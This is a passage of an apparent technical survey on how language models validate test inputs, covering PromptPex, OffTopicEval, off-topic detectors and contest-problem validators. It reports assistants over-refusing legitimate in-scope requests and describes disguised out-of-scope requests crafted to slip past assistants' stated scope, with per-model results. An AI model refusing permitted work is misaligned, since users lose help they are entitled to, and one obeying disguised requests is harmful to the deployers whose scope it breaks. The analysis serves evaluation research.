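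A researcher could do something similar with prompts. They could delete "Return only the part of speech tag" from the prompt, run each suite on the damaged version, and judge the outputs against the original prompt. The better suite would reveal the deletion more often. The judge would still make errors, but running the same suite on the undamaged prompt would show how many failures to expect without the fault. Models often meet requirements that nobody has stated, so some deletions would change nothing, and the researcher would have to leave them out of the count.

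## Recorded cases of misreading the task

Neither evaluation of PromptPex measured how often its validator was wrong, but the first recorded a mistake that spoiled the validity check for a whole prompt. Sharma and colleagues describe the mistake in only one sentence and a footnote, but they also print the prompt and the validator's instructions, which is enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

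### Modern requests to a Shakespearean writer

The prompt, from a public Microsoft catalogue, sets up "a Shakespearean writing assistant" that helps people write stories, poems and songs with words like "thou" and "hath". It quotes three lines of Shakespeare and gives one sample exchange, in which a user asks in modern English for a short text turning down a dinner invitation. The assistant's reply declines "thy invitation". Users can write however they like, since only the reply has to sound like Shakespeare.

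For a prompt that calls for Shakespearean output, PromptPex generated suitable test inputs, including "Write an excuse note for not doing my chores" and a request for a dialogue about choosing a TV show. But its validator marked so many of the tests as invalid that Sharma and colleagues name this prompt as the exception among their eight. According to their footnote, the validator "was confused and thought the input should be shakespearean text as well".

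They don't list the rejected requests or print the specification that the validator used. But the validator never received the prompt, and its instructions required a judgement "grounded exclusively in the input specification". Any requirement about Shakespeare must therefore have reached it through that specification, probably like this:

1. The prompt requires the output to be in Shakespeare's style.
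2. A separate model call extracts the input specification. Its instructions are to ignore the output, but it can hardly describe the requests without mentioning what people ask for. It writes something like "The input is a Shakespearean writing request."
3. This line could mean a request for Shakespearean writing or a writing request in Shakespearean language.
4. The validator applies the second meaning, finds no "thou" or "hath" in the request about chores, and answers "ERR".

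The extraction alone could also have caused the error, by stating outright that requests must use Shakespearean language. In that case, the validator followed its instructions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the error to the validator, but the published details fit either account. The validator had no access to the sample exchange, which would have shown that requests in modern language are fine. A developer who read the specification could have fixed the problem by adding "Requests may be in any style."

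The mistake probably had little effect on the evaluation's overall figures. The published percentages are consistent with 42 Shakespeare tests and eight failures on them across the four models, out of roughly 330 failures for all the prompts. Even if the validator rejected all eight, they would make up less than a tenth of the failures it marked as invalid.

### Output requirements in the input specification

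The input specifications generated from two other prompts in the same evaluation included requirements that belong to the output. One was the image prompt, which says "Always generate texts in English". Its specification applied this rule to the user's description, but "generate" almost certainly refers to the text the model produces.

It is less clear what the same prompt's 80-word limit for "each description" applies to. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it applies to the user's text, and they treat an extracted output rule about 80 words as another sign of confusion. But the prompt ends with an instruction to give the result "within a brief, singular paragraph", which suggests that the limit applies to the finished prompt. If so, the extracted rule was right and the tool's builders misread the sentence.

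The other case is the news-sorting prompt, where the model included the four permitted answers in the specification's definition of a news article. The model had some grounds for this, because the prompt begins, "A news article can be classified as one of the following categories", which literally means that every news article fits one of the four. Sharma and colleagues accept this definition if the developer intended it, and otherwise recommend rewriting the prompt with a more general definition.

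*VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar mistake in programs that a model had written to check the work of AI agents. These programs judge finished work, not test inputs, but they too enforced restrictions that the task didn't contain. Three had an incomplete list of categories and together failed correct solutions 27 times. Five others rejected solutions in a format that the task allowed.

### Exceptions and permissions

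A model can also mistake an exception for a prohibition. PromptPex's extraction instructions guard against this by defining as valid any input that the prompt handles in a special way, such as a word that should return "Unknown". Sharma and colleagues concede that a developer may not want such words, but note that "the prompt does not imply that". They don't report how often the error occurred before they added this safeguard, or whether it occurred afterwards.

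The same problem can arise with other prompts. One of the eight extracts the names of AI models from the abstracts of research papers and returns "NA" if it finds none. An abstract without model names is a valid input, and real users will send many. A validator that requires every abstract to contain a name would reject the tests that show whether the model invents one.

However, an exception in a prompt doesn't always describe an input that the developer wants to support. Sharma and colleagues compare these fallback answers to error codes, which programs often return because the caller sent something invalid. "CantAnswer" could be a normal result for a difficult word or a warning that the calling code is broken. They instruct the model to treat inputs that lead to these answers as valid, but they also tell it that any possible input is valid, whatever the prompt says about it. Taken literally,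 this would admit "The dog barked; cat", even though the prompt requires the word to come from the sentence.

A related mistake is to read a permission as an obligation. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave GPT-5 plain-language requirements and asked for examples that satisfied each one and examples that violated it. One requirement for a photo-sharing network was that users "can see ads posted by everyone". GPT-5 read "can" as "must", so its example of a violation was a user who had not seen a certain ad. It made this mistake in all three runs.

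### Made-up words and compounds

A generator that writes tests with made-up words may be producing invalid inputs, and a validator that keeps those tests may be wrong to accept them. One passage of the PromptPex paper excludes such words from the part-of-speech prompt's domain, but another praises the test on the made-up word "shenative".

The first passage also excludes numbers and empty strings, but of the three, only the empty string is clearly invalid under the prompt, since it contains neither a sentence nor a word. Numbers have their own tag, as do symbols and possessive endings such as "'s", so "word" in the prompt apparently means any piece of a sentence that can take a tag. Made-up words are the only borderline case. The prompt doesn't exclude them, and the context often suggests a tag. In the other test that Sharma and colleagues praise, "The xylophone zxylophone harmonizes", the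 invented word looks like a noun.

Whether accepting "shenative" is a false acceptance therefore depends on how the developer plans to use the prompt. A developer who tags edited textbook sentences will never encounter such a word and can reasonably call the test invalid, while one who tags social media posts, where new coinages and typing errors are common, would want to keep it. The prompt is a benchmark adapted from another research paper, with no surrounding software or users, so there is no developer to ask. Calling the validator wrong would assume an intention that nobody recorded. The contradiction in the paper is better evidence that the boundary between valid and invalid inputs is unsettled than that the validator made a false acceptance.

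The extracted specification excludes "ice cream" by requiring a single word. Sharma and colleagues say that sending a compound would lead to undefined behaviour, most likely "Unknown" or "CantAnswer". The list of tags doesn't settle whether a compound is a valid input. The tag for a singular or mass noun fits "ice cream" well, but the tag for possessive endings suggests a system that divides text into small pieces and tags each one separately. Such a system would tag "ice" and "cream" as separate nouns, so the compound would not be a suitable input. The word "single" also creates a problem, because a strict validator could use it to reject "'s", even though the prompt provides a tag for it.

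Microsoft's *Overview* of the tool prints a newer version of the prompt that describes the input as two numbered items and shows a semicolon between them. This specifies the format, as Sharma and colleagues had suggested a developer might want to do. The second item is still "a word contained in that sentence", so it is still unclear how to treat compounds and made-up words.

Having a model interpret the prompt several times won't reliably reveal such gaps. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with missing details, collecting ten answers per task. The missing details made answers more varied on average, but for 50.3 to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, all ten programs behaved identically. Similarly, if ten extractions all specify "a single word", the model may just be making the same guess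 every time. Disagreement between runs is more informative because it points to something the prompt leaves unclear.

### Judging the program instead of the evidence

*Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026), a study of software checking, recorded a different kind of misreading, with much higher error rates. It gave a small, older coding model packages of evidence about Java programs and asked whether the evidence applied to the program in question. The packages came from JBMC, a tool that searches for counterexamples, which are inputs on which a Java program fails.

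In one program, create(x) returns nothing when x is 0, so entry(x) fails when it tries to use the result. The valid package covers every value from 0 to 15 and reports the failure. An invalid package leaves out 0 and reports success, which is correct for the values it covers but doesn't apply to the program's full range. The study used 20 such programs, each with one valid package and five misleading ones. Other misleading packages contained, for example, an outdated version of the program or an unproven assumption about one of its functions.

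The model accepted at most 3% of the invalid packages but rejected 70 to 100% of the valid ones. Adding JBMC's raw output made it reject even more valid packages. In a second set of 120 packages, built from new templates, the model then rejected every valid package. Al Mamun and colleagues inspected some of its explanations and found that it had rejected accurate evidence of a bug because the program contained the bug. It had judged whether the program was safe instead of whether the evidence applied. Overall accuracy would have hidden this failure, because a model that rejects all 120 packages gets 100 of them right.

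The design leaves room for other explanations. Every valid package reported a failure and every invalid one reported success, so a model that was biased against reports of failure, or that rejected almost everything, would produce much the same results. In another of the study's experiments, the same model assessed four defective programs three times each and judged the defect harmless in 11 of the 12 assessments, although each program came with a matching counterexample. The model may therefore have rejected the valid packages mainly for some reason other than recognizing that the programs were unsafe. Al Mamun and colleagues didn't count how many of the model's explanations showed the confusion they describe.

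A simple program avoided both kinds of error and classified all 240 packages correctly. It compared each package's recorded version, input range, required checks and assumptions with the task's requirements. The packages were easy to classify because the defects in the invalid ones were explicit in those fields. The paper notes that the program might reject a valid package written in an unfamiliar form.

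In the Shakespeare case, too, the validator applied the wrong standard. It held the user's request to a requirement meant for the reply, and so rejected a whole class of good inputs. A second run would probably have repeated the mistake in both cases. The Shakespeare validator was at least judging the right object, and a corrected specification would have helped it. The coding model needed a different remedy, because it had the relevant information but judged the wrong object and answered another question.

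### Causes and checks

These cases have four main causes:

| Cause | Recorded cases | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Output rule read as input rule | Shakespearean requests, English picture descriptions, the four news categories | Trace every line of the specification to the prompt |
| Task performed instead of input checked | Valid counterexamples rejected because the program was unsafe | Use inputs for which the two questions have opposite answers |
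| Exception or permission read as a restriction | Words that should return "Unknown" (a risk the tool's authors foresaw), "can" read as "must" | Write a test for every exception and confirm that the validator accepts it |
| Boundary left open by the prompt | Made-up words, compounds | Ask the developer and record the answer |

The causes can overlap. The opening sentence of the news-sorting prompt defines news articles narrowly, so the developer may have to decide whether the extraction was wrong.

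For the first cause, the developer finds the prompt sentence behind each line of the specification and checks whether that sentence describes the prompt's input or its output. A line with no such sentence was invented. A faster check is to run the prompt's own examples through the validator. Sharma and colleagues would have found the Shakespeare problem this way with a single input, the dinner request. However, the news-sorting prompt's four examples would all pass, since each fits its category. That prompt needs an example that fits none of the permitted answers, such as a restaurant review.

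To find out whether a validator is performing the task instead of checking validity, the developer needs two kinds of input. One is valid input for which the task has a negative result, such as an abstract with no model names. The other is invalid input for which the task has an easy answer, such as "The dog barked; cat", where "cat" is a noun. If the validator rejects the first and accepts the second, it is performing the task. The evidence study had no valid packages that reported success and no invalid ones that reported failure, so its results have several explanations.

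Exceptions are the easiest to check, because prompts usually introduce them with "if". The part-of-speech prompt has two exceptions, and the name-extraction prompt has one, which applies if no names are found or the model is unsure. The developer first decides whether each exception covers a real case or reports an error by the caller, then includes only the real cases in the tests that the validator has to accept.

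Studying the prompt more closely can't settle an open boundary, so somebody has to decide where it lies. The developer could add the decision to the prompt, but Yang and colleagues, in their study of unstated requirements, found that putting every requirement into one prompt made models perform worse, because models have difficulty following long and complex instructions. Adding a line to the input specification instead avoids this problem, but the model under test never receives that line, so it still has no instruction about which tag to return for "ice cream". If compounds matter for the software, the prompt has to mention them as well.

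### How often such errors occur

These cases don't show how common the errors are, because recorded cases tend to be the large and obvious ones. Sharma and colleagues noticed the Shakespeare problem because it affected much of a suite. If the validator had wrongly rejected only 2 of the 42 requests, the total would have looked normal and the paper would probably not have mentioned the errors.

False acceptances are even less likely to appear in such reports. Anyone who reads a rejected request for an excuse note can see that the rejection was wrong, but an invalid input that passes the filter looks like any other test in the suite. The clear validator error in the PromptPex paper is a false rejection, but that doesn't mean false rejections are more common.

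It is also unclear whether newer models still make the Shakespeare mistake. Almost every test in the second evaluation passed validation, but the same would have happened if the specification had required Shakespearean requests and the generator had followed it.

The other studies have similar limits. The evidence study reports percentages, but only for one model on packages designed to be misleading. *VerifierBench* traced 119 wrong rejections to 16 checking programs, but selected those programs because they had failed, and says its analysis identifies "mechanisms rather than their prevalence". It does show how a mistake can escape an author's own tests. Eight of the 16 programs had never fully passed a correct solution while the model was writing them, so one known-good example should have revealed the problem. The other eight apparently had passed one, but later rejected other correct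 solutions.

An overall error rate can mislead when the errors are concentrated in a few places. Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 for 774 tests over three runs, and 14 of them (1.8%) contradicted the official interpretation of the requirement being tested. Nine of the 14 came from one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, whereas the official answer counted only those who teach a course together. As a result, all nine examples meant to violate that requirement, three from each run, were wrong. Students had also found it the hardest of the 15 requirements in its group, with 312 different wrong formalisations. The average error rate would be of little use to a developer whose prompt contained a similarly ambiguous word.

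Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five older models whether programs met their written requirements, using more than 700 programming tasks that each had one correct and one faulty program. They then classified the reasons the models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In 14.1% of cases the model had added a requirement, and in 11.7% it had misread one. In the largest group, 48.2%, the model broadly claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. These percentages describe the reasons the models gave, which may not be what caused the rejections.

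Jin and Chen's results also cast doubt on asking validators to explain their verdicts. On the MBPP exercises, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it answered only yes or no, 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to propose a fix as well. For Mistral's model, however, explanations reduced wrong rejections. The results also may not apply to PromptPex's validator, which gives its reasons first, because Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation. A developer can measure the effect by running the same known-valid inputs through the validator with and without the request for reasons.

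## Validators compared with human judgement and labelled scope tests

Recorded mistakes show how a validator can go wrong, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers need inputs labelled independently of the validator. A program can label them when validity depends only on length or format. Whether an input belongs to a task usually depends on the input's meaning, so researchers have asked people to judge that.

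### Image validators and 220 people

An early comparison, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), studied image classifiers, which learn from examples to name what a picture contains. Like an LLM given a prompt, a classifier produces an output for any input. An animal classifier given a picture of a car will name an animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore defined a valid input as one that a person can confidently give one of the task's labels.

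The researchers ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing picture. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers a generative model uses to produce a picture, and DeepJanus changes the outline of a digit.

Two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, then judged the images. Each uses a network that has learned to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. The network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects any image that differs too much from its rebuilt version. Two of the 220 human assessors also judged each image, and each either chose a label or marked the image as outside the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two assessors disagreed, which left 914 of 1,080.

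The validators called 84% of the images valid and matched the human verdicts 78% of the time. That sounds respectable, but people considered about 90% of the 914 images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have matched them 90% of the time. The paper's counts, added up over all the generators, show where the errors fell:

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images rejected | 216 of 819 (26%) | 107 of 819 (13%) |
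| Invalid images accepted | 55 of 95 (58%) | 66 of 95 (69%) |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house-number images from DeepJanus, and it rejected 75 of those 76 images whether or not they were valid. Among the other images, it accepted all 65 invalid ones and rejected 61 valid ones. The dropped images were probably the hardest to judge, so the real error rates may be higher.

Both validators measured how much an image resembled the training data, not whether a person could label it. The handwritten digits in the training data all had black backgrounds. DeepXplore often made the background lighter, and the validators rejected most of these images although people could still read the digits. With photographs, the validators accepted patchworks that people didn't recognise as objects, because the network had learned so many small visual features that it could rebuild almost anything.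 A language model that validates text could make a similar mistake if it rejected a sentence for being unusual.

Later researchers have tried to improve or replace these validators. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several image measures and has people label selected examples, which worked significantly better than using one measure. *XMutant* (2025) still uses SelfOracle for images, citing its high agreement with people, but uses ChatGPT to check the validity of film reviews because human judgements of text are subjective and can be inconsistent. A model may well be more consistent, but if people disagree about whether a review is valid, the model's answer doesn't settle the question.

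### Valid inputs that lose their label

A valid input can still make a bad test if its expected label is wrong. The generators made small changes to images with a known label, such as 5, and kept that label on the assumption that it still applied. If the changes turn a 5 into a 1, the image is still a valid house number, but the generator records a failure when the classifier correctly outputs "1".

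People judged 90% of the house numbers Sinvad generated to be valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers did. Most of the reported failures on valid house numbers were therefore checked against the wrong answer.

Tests of prompts can go wrong in the same way. In the input "She runs every morning; runs", the word to tag, "runs", is a verb. If a tool rewrites the input as "Her morning runs are long; runs", it is still valid, but "runs" is now a noun. A validator should accept both versions, so it can't detect that the stored expected output is now wrong. A developer who compares answers with stored tags has to check the tags again after every rewrite.

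In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used 364 human assessors to distinguish valid images that kept their label, valid images that had lost it, and invalid images. Simple generative models were good enough for handwritten digits. On more complex pictures, diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label.

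### Testing whether a model keeps to its stated scope

For text, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large test of this kind of decision. It measures whether a model with a stated purpose answers requests within that purpose and refuses others. The benchmark includes instructions for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments and one that answers basic banking questions. The instructions list what the assistant may do, what it must not do, and how to decline.

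The requests came from three sources:

- **In scope.** ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 questions for each assistant. Three people classified them, and Lei and colleagues kept only questions that all three considered in scope.
- **Plainly out of scope.** All assistants received the same 3,351 questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test.
- **Disguised.** Llama 3.3 70B rewrote every MMLU question to look like a normal request to each assistant, but left the actual question unchanged.

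The paper's example starts with a request for "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction. The disguised version is a request for the assistant to classify "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

The benchmark reports an acceptance rate for in-scope requests and a refusal rate for out-of-scope ones. If the model were a validator, whatever is missing from 100% would be its rate of false rejection in the first case and of false acceptance in the second. These are some of the English results:

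| Model | In scope, accepted | Plainly out of scope, refused | Disguised, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

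All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but the table still shows that one rate is a poor guide to the others. Qwen-3 235B is nearly perfect on undisguised requests but does worse on disguised ones. Mistral 24B and GPT-4o mini refuse most out-of-scope requests, but they also refuse more than a quarter of legitimate ones. A test with only out-of-scope requests would have ranked both above GPT-5.

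Some of the labels may be wrong. To screen the MMLU questions, Lei and colleagues had a small model compare each question with the instructions of one randomly chosen assistant, then used the question for all 21 assistants. A question about nutrition could be out of scope for the banking assistant it was checked against but in scope for a health assistant. Such cases are probably rare, since Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of the plain questions and still accepted most legitimate requests.

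A bigger limitation is that the benchmark has few borderline requests, which are the ones validators have the most trouble with. Requiring unanimous approval removes doubtful in-scope questions, and most school and university exam questions are far from anything a banking assistant does. A customer's question about whether to take out a loan is much closer to the boundary, because the instructions allow general banking questions but forbid financial advice.

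### Acting on a request and classifying it

A validator and a purpose-bound assistant both judge whether an input fits a written task description, but the validator only returns a verdict, while the assistant has to answer or decline the request. An assistant could recognise a request as out of scope and answer it anyway, because models learn to be helpful. It could also refuse for a reason unrelated to scope. The disguised requests include an instruction not to refuse, and the assistant's own instructions warn against manipulation, so it may refuse because the request looks like an attack. This might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more disguised requests than plain ones.

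An experiment by Lei and colleagues supports this distinction. They divided the instructions into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions when it had only the opening description, and 33% when it also had the lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour. The next part, which in the printed instructions covers resisting manipulation, raised the rate to 73%. The scope was already clear before that part was added, so much of the earlier failure to refuse probably had a cause other than misunderstanding the scope.

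Their most effective remedy also makes the assistant work more like a validator. After the user's message, they added text asking the model to refocus on its instructions and begin its reply with "[Yes]" or "[No]" to show whether it would respond. Llama then refused 85% of disguised requests instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. Other models refused more of the legitimate requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised requests, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of legitimate ones, down from 97%. The added text both reminds the model of its instructions and forces an explicit decision, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

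*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) allows a more direct comparison because it tests GPT-4o mini both as an assistant that must refuse off-topic requests and as a classifier that only labels them. As the assistant, it refused 91% of off-topic requests, and 15% of its refusals were wrong. As the classifier, it caught 99% of off-topic requests, and 5% of the requests it flagged were legitimate. Models may therefore judge scope better as validators than results for purpose-bound assistants suggest.

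Errors can also carry over within a conversation. After Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised request, its refusal rate for plain out-of-scope questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. A validator that judges each input in a separate call avoids this problem.

### Labels written by a model

Chua and colleagues, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency and the National University of Singapore, wanted a detector for off-topic requests that developers could use before they had real users. They had GPT-4o invent instructions for many kinds of assistant and write on-topic and off-topic requests for each. They varied the subject, length and style, and added random seed words to avoid repetition. This produced more than two million pairs of instructions and requests, half of them off-topic. They labelled each pair by what GPT-4o had been told to write, so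 nobody had to read the requests.

They then trained two small models, a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder, on part of this data. The cross-encoder processes the instructions and the request together, while the bi-encoder first processes them separately. On 17,201 pairs not used in training, the cross-encoder flagged 99% of off-topic requests and the bi-encoder 95%. If the test set was also evenly split between on-topic and off-topic requests, each model wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic ones.

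The results were weaker on four outside collections of harmful requests, which Chua and colleagues paired with random assistants:

| Collection | Cross-encoder, caught | Bi-encoder, caught |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Harmful requests from a local context | 74% | 86% |

The cross-encoder was better on the synthetic data and worse on all four outside collections, so a developer who chose by synthetic score would have picked the wrong model for this purpose. The outside collections are an imperfect test of off-topic detection, though, because JailbreakBench also contains harmless requests, which the evaluation apparently counted as on-topic. A harmless request paired with a random specialised assistant will usually be off-topic, so some of the recorded false alarms were probably correct detections.

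Labels written by a model can't show whether that model classifies requests by the task's correct scope. If GPT-4o treats loan advice as part of general banking help, it will write such requests as on-topic examples, the detector will learn to accept them, and tests on the held-out pairs will count this as correct. Chua and colleagues also tested their detectors on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, with similar results. This is good evidence that the detectors hadn't just learned GPT-4o's writing style, but the other models may set the same limits on a task. The labels also can't show which requests real users will send.

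A later study, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), had real requests with human labels. It describes a small off-topic detector for a cash-management chatbot at JPMorgan, trained on 250 real, harmless queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. One model wrote the synthetic queries and another tried to tell them from real ones. The second model's explanations helped make the next batch more realistic. The test set contained 154 legitimate and 46 off-topic queries, all from real use.

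The trained detector classified 76% of these queries correctly, while accepting every query would have been correct for 77%. Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, which weights both classes equally. The detector scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 using a prompt another model wrote. Together, accuracy and macro F1 imply that the detector caught about 21 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 23 legitimate ones, while GPT-5.2 caught only about 2 and wrongly flagged about 12.

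These rates are far worse than those on synthetic pairs. One small test set from one chatbot can't show how large the gap is in general, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with a carefully written prompt. One possible cause is the training data, in which every legitimate example was real and every off-topic example was synthetic. A detector could therefore learn to recognise synthetic writing instead of off-topic content, which wouldn't help on a test set of real queries. When the researchers trained the same model on synthetic queries generated in a single pass, without the feedback on realism, its macro F1 was only 0.45.

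Labels based on where the data came from have a similar problem. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) enforce a medical assistant's scope by checking its responses instead of the requests. For training, they labelled answers from a medical collection as in scope and answers from general question-and-answer and chat collections as out of scope. No model has to judge each item, but the collections differ in style as well as subject.

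### Audits that cover only accepted tests

Several research teams have had people check generated tests directly. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that test whether agents behave safely, for example whether a file-management agent deletes files without permission. For each of 16 risk categories, experts wrote seven examples and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more candidates. A filter that combined scores from Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed rules kept 60 of each 100, or 960 of 1,600.

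Two annotators, both students with a background in AI, then reviewed 160 of the scenarios that the filter had kept. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its risk category, how realistic it was, and how well its tools suited the task. A judgement passed if all three ratings were at least 3. Of the 320 judgements, 307 passed (95.9%), and the annotators agreed on whether the scenario passed in 147 of the 160 cases (91.9%).

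The agreement figure is weak evidence that the annotators judged the scenarios reliably. They gave 13 failing judgements in total and disagreed on 13 scenarios. Each disagreement involves exactly one failing judgement, so they never failed the same scenario. Two people who each failed a few scenarios at random would have agreed about as often. According to the paper, each annotator spent two hours on the task, or an average of 45 seconds per scenario. Both may have missed some faults, or the scenarios may have had so few faults that the disagreements were just matters of taste.

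The audit also left out all 640 discarded candidates. It can show how many bad scenarios got through the filter, but not how many good ones the filter removed. If 95.9% of the kept scenarios are valid, there are about 921 valid ones among the 960. Two very different filters could have produced this result:

| Valid scenarios among the 640 discarded | Share of all valid scenarios that the filter removed |
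|---|---|
| 40 | 4% |
| 540 | 37% |

Reviewing more of the kept scenarios would not distinguish these cases or give the filter's false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many invalid scenarios the filter rejected. STELLAR's 93.5% validity rate, by contrast, measures the generator alone, because no validator had filtered the requests.

Jia and colleagues could have divided the same amount of reviewing between kept and discarded scenarios. If 20 of 80 randomly chosen discards had been valid, about 160 of all 640 discards would be valid, and the filter would have removed about 15% of all valid scenarios. Some of those losses would be intentional, because the filter also limited how many scenarios covered similar subjects, so the reviewers would need to know why it had discarded each one.

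Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated the scenarios in *Guardian Agent Bench* from agents' instructions and tools. At least two people reviewed each scenario that passed the automatic checks, and the team kept it only if both approved. Annotators gave reasons for their rejections, such as an ambiguous request or a wrong expected sequence of tool calls, and the team used these reasons to improve the generator's instructions over three rounds. The final benchmark has 580 scenarios.

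This process improves the generator, but it still doesn't measure false rejection. Requiring two approvals makes that error more likely, as does requiring a unanimous vote among models. The annotators also saw how three strong agents had handled each scenario. This can help them spot a wrong expected answer, but it may also make them suspect scenarios that all three agents fail, which are the tests a developer most wants to keep.

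Naik and colleagues also excluded scenarios that an agent could complete correctly in several ways, because scoring against a single expected sequence of tool calls would have marked some correct solutions as wrong. This made scoring more reliable but removed requests that real users send. Even if an audit found all 580 remaining scenarios valid, it would not reveal that these requests were missing.

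## Validators for constraints that a program can check

Those comparisons needed people because only a person could settle what an input meant. Programming contests are an easier case because a program can check most of the limits on an input exactly. A contest problem describes its input in ordinary language, with limits such as "n is at most 1,000", and contestants write programs that rely on those limits. Researchers can take valid inputs from the problem's own examples, make invalid ones by breaking a stated limit, and count how often a validator rejects a valid input or accepts an invalid one.

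### From a sentence to a program

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, print a problem that gives three whole numbers, X, Y and K, and asks for two line segments at right angles to each other. Both segments must fit in a box X wide and Y high, start and end at whole-number coordinates, and be at least K long. The problem also guarantees that an answer exists. A validator therefore needs two checks:

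- X and Y are between 1 and 1,000, and K is between 1 and 1,414.
- 2 × min(X, Y)² ≥ K²

The validator's writer has to work out the second check because the problem's text doesn't state it. Rotating a segment by 90 degrees swaps its width and height, so for both segments to fit, a segment of length K must have a width and a height no greater than the box's shorter side. The longest segments that meet this condition are the two diagonals of a square with that side length.

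The validator should accept "4 4 5", because 32 is at least 25, and reject "4 4 6", because 32 is less than 36. Zhou and colleagues use this pair as their example and explain that the second input is invalid because the box's diagonal is only about 5.66 long. From that explanation, a model could easily write a validator that checks only whether a segment of length K fits along the diagonal. That validator would handle both inputs correctly, but it would also accept "3 4 5", which has no answer because the box's diagonals, though exactly 5 long, don't cross at right angles.

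### Having a model write the validator

Three projects from 2025 had language models write validators like this for thousands of problems. They differ mainly in how they look for mistakes.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model-based agent to write a program that generates test inputs and another to write the validator. When the validator rejects an input, it reports which constraint the input broke and, where possible, on which line. The first agent then revises its program until every input passes.

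The validator is tested on the sample inputs printed with each problem. These are known to be valid, so if the validator rejects one, the agent has to correct the validator. Yang and colleagues did the same calibration with official test inputs. Neither check can reveal a constraint missing from the validator, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect one the agent overlooked.

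One of their own demonstrations contains such mistakes. The problem gives maps of countries drawn as polygons, requires that no two countries share any area, and allows at most 35 maps. The printed validator never counts the maps. It reports an overlap only if a corner of one country is strictly inside another or two borders cross. If two countries are the same square in the same place, every corner lies on the other's border and no borders cross, so the validator accepts the map. The agent understood the overlap constraint and wrote comments explaining it, but coded it too loosely. Both faults make the validator accept invalid inputs, so running it on valid samples could not have exposed them.

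*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which produced the HardTests dataset, has GPT-4o write a Python function that returns true or false for each input, instead of judging the inputs directly. The function is meant to check data types, ranges, numerical relations and logical constraints. He, Choi and colleagues also show this function to the model when it writes the test inputs, because they found that this produces more valid ones. However, this also exposes the model to any mistake in the validator. If the function wrongly requires at least two items, the model may never write a test with one.

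AutoCode also checks validators on invalid inputs. A model writes 40 labelled inputs, of which 10 are valid and 30 are *near-valid* (invalid, but only a small change away from being valid). The model then writes three candidate validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. Near-valid inputs are a good choice because almost any validator will reject obvious nonsense. But the same model writes the labels and the validators, so if it wrongly labels "3 4 5" as having an answer, a validator that makes the same mistake will score higher. The total score can also be misleading, because a validator that rejected everything would get 30 out of 40. Scoring the valid and invalid inputs separately would prevent this.

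### Error rates for programs and for inputs

AutoCode's published error rates are easy to mistake for validator error rates. They measure how well the finished tests judge contestants' programs. A false positive is a wrong program that passes all the tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails one:

| Problems | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed |
|---|---|---|
| 7,538 older problems | 3.7% | 14.1% |
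| 720 recent problems | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The validator only indirectly affects the rates in both columns. If it accepts an invalid input, correct programs may crash on it and fail. If it rejects a valid input, a wrong program may pass, unless another test catches the same bug. A validator could discard a third of all valid inputs without changing either rate if the remaining tests were varied enough. The rates also depend on the generator and on the program that compares answers.

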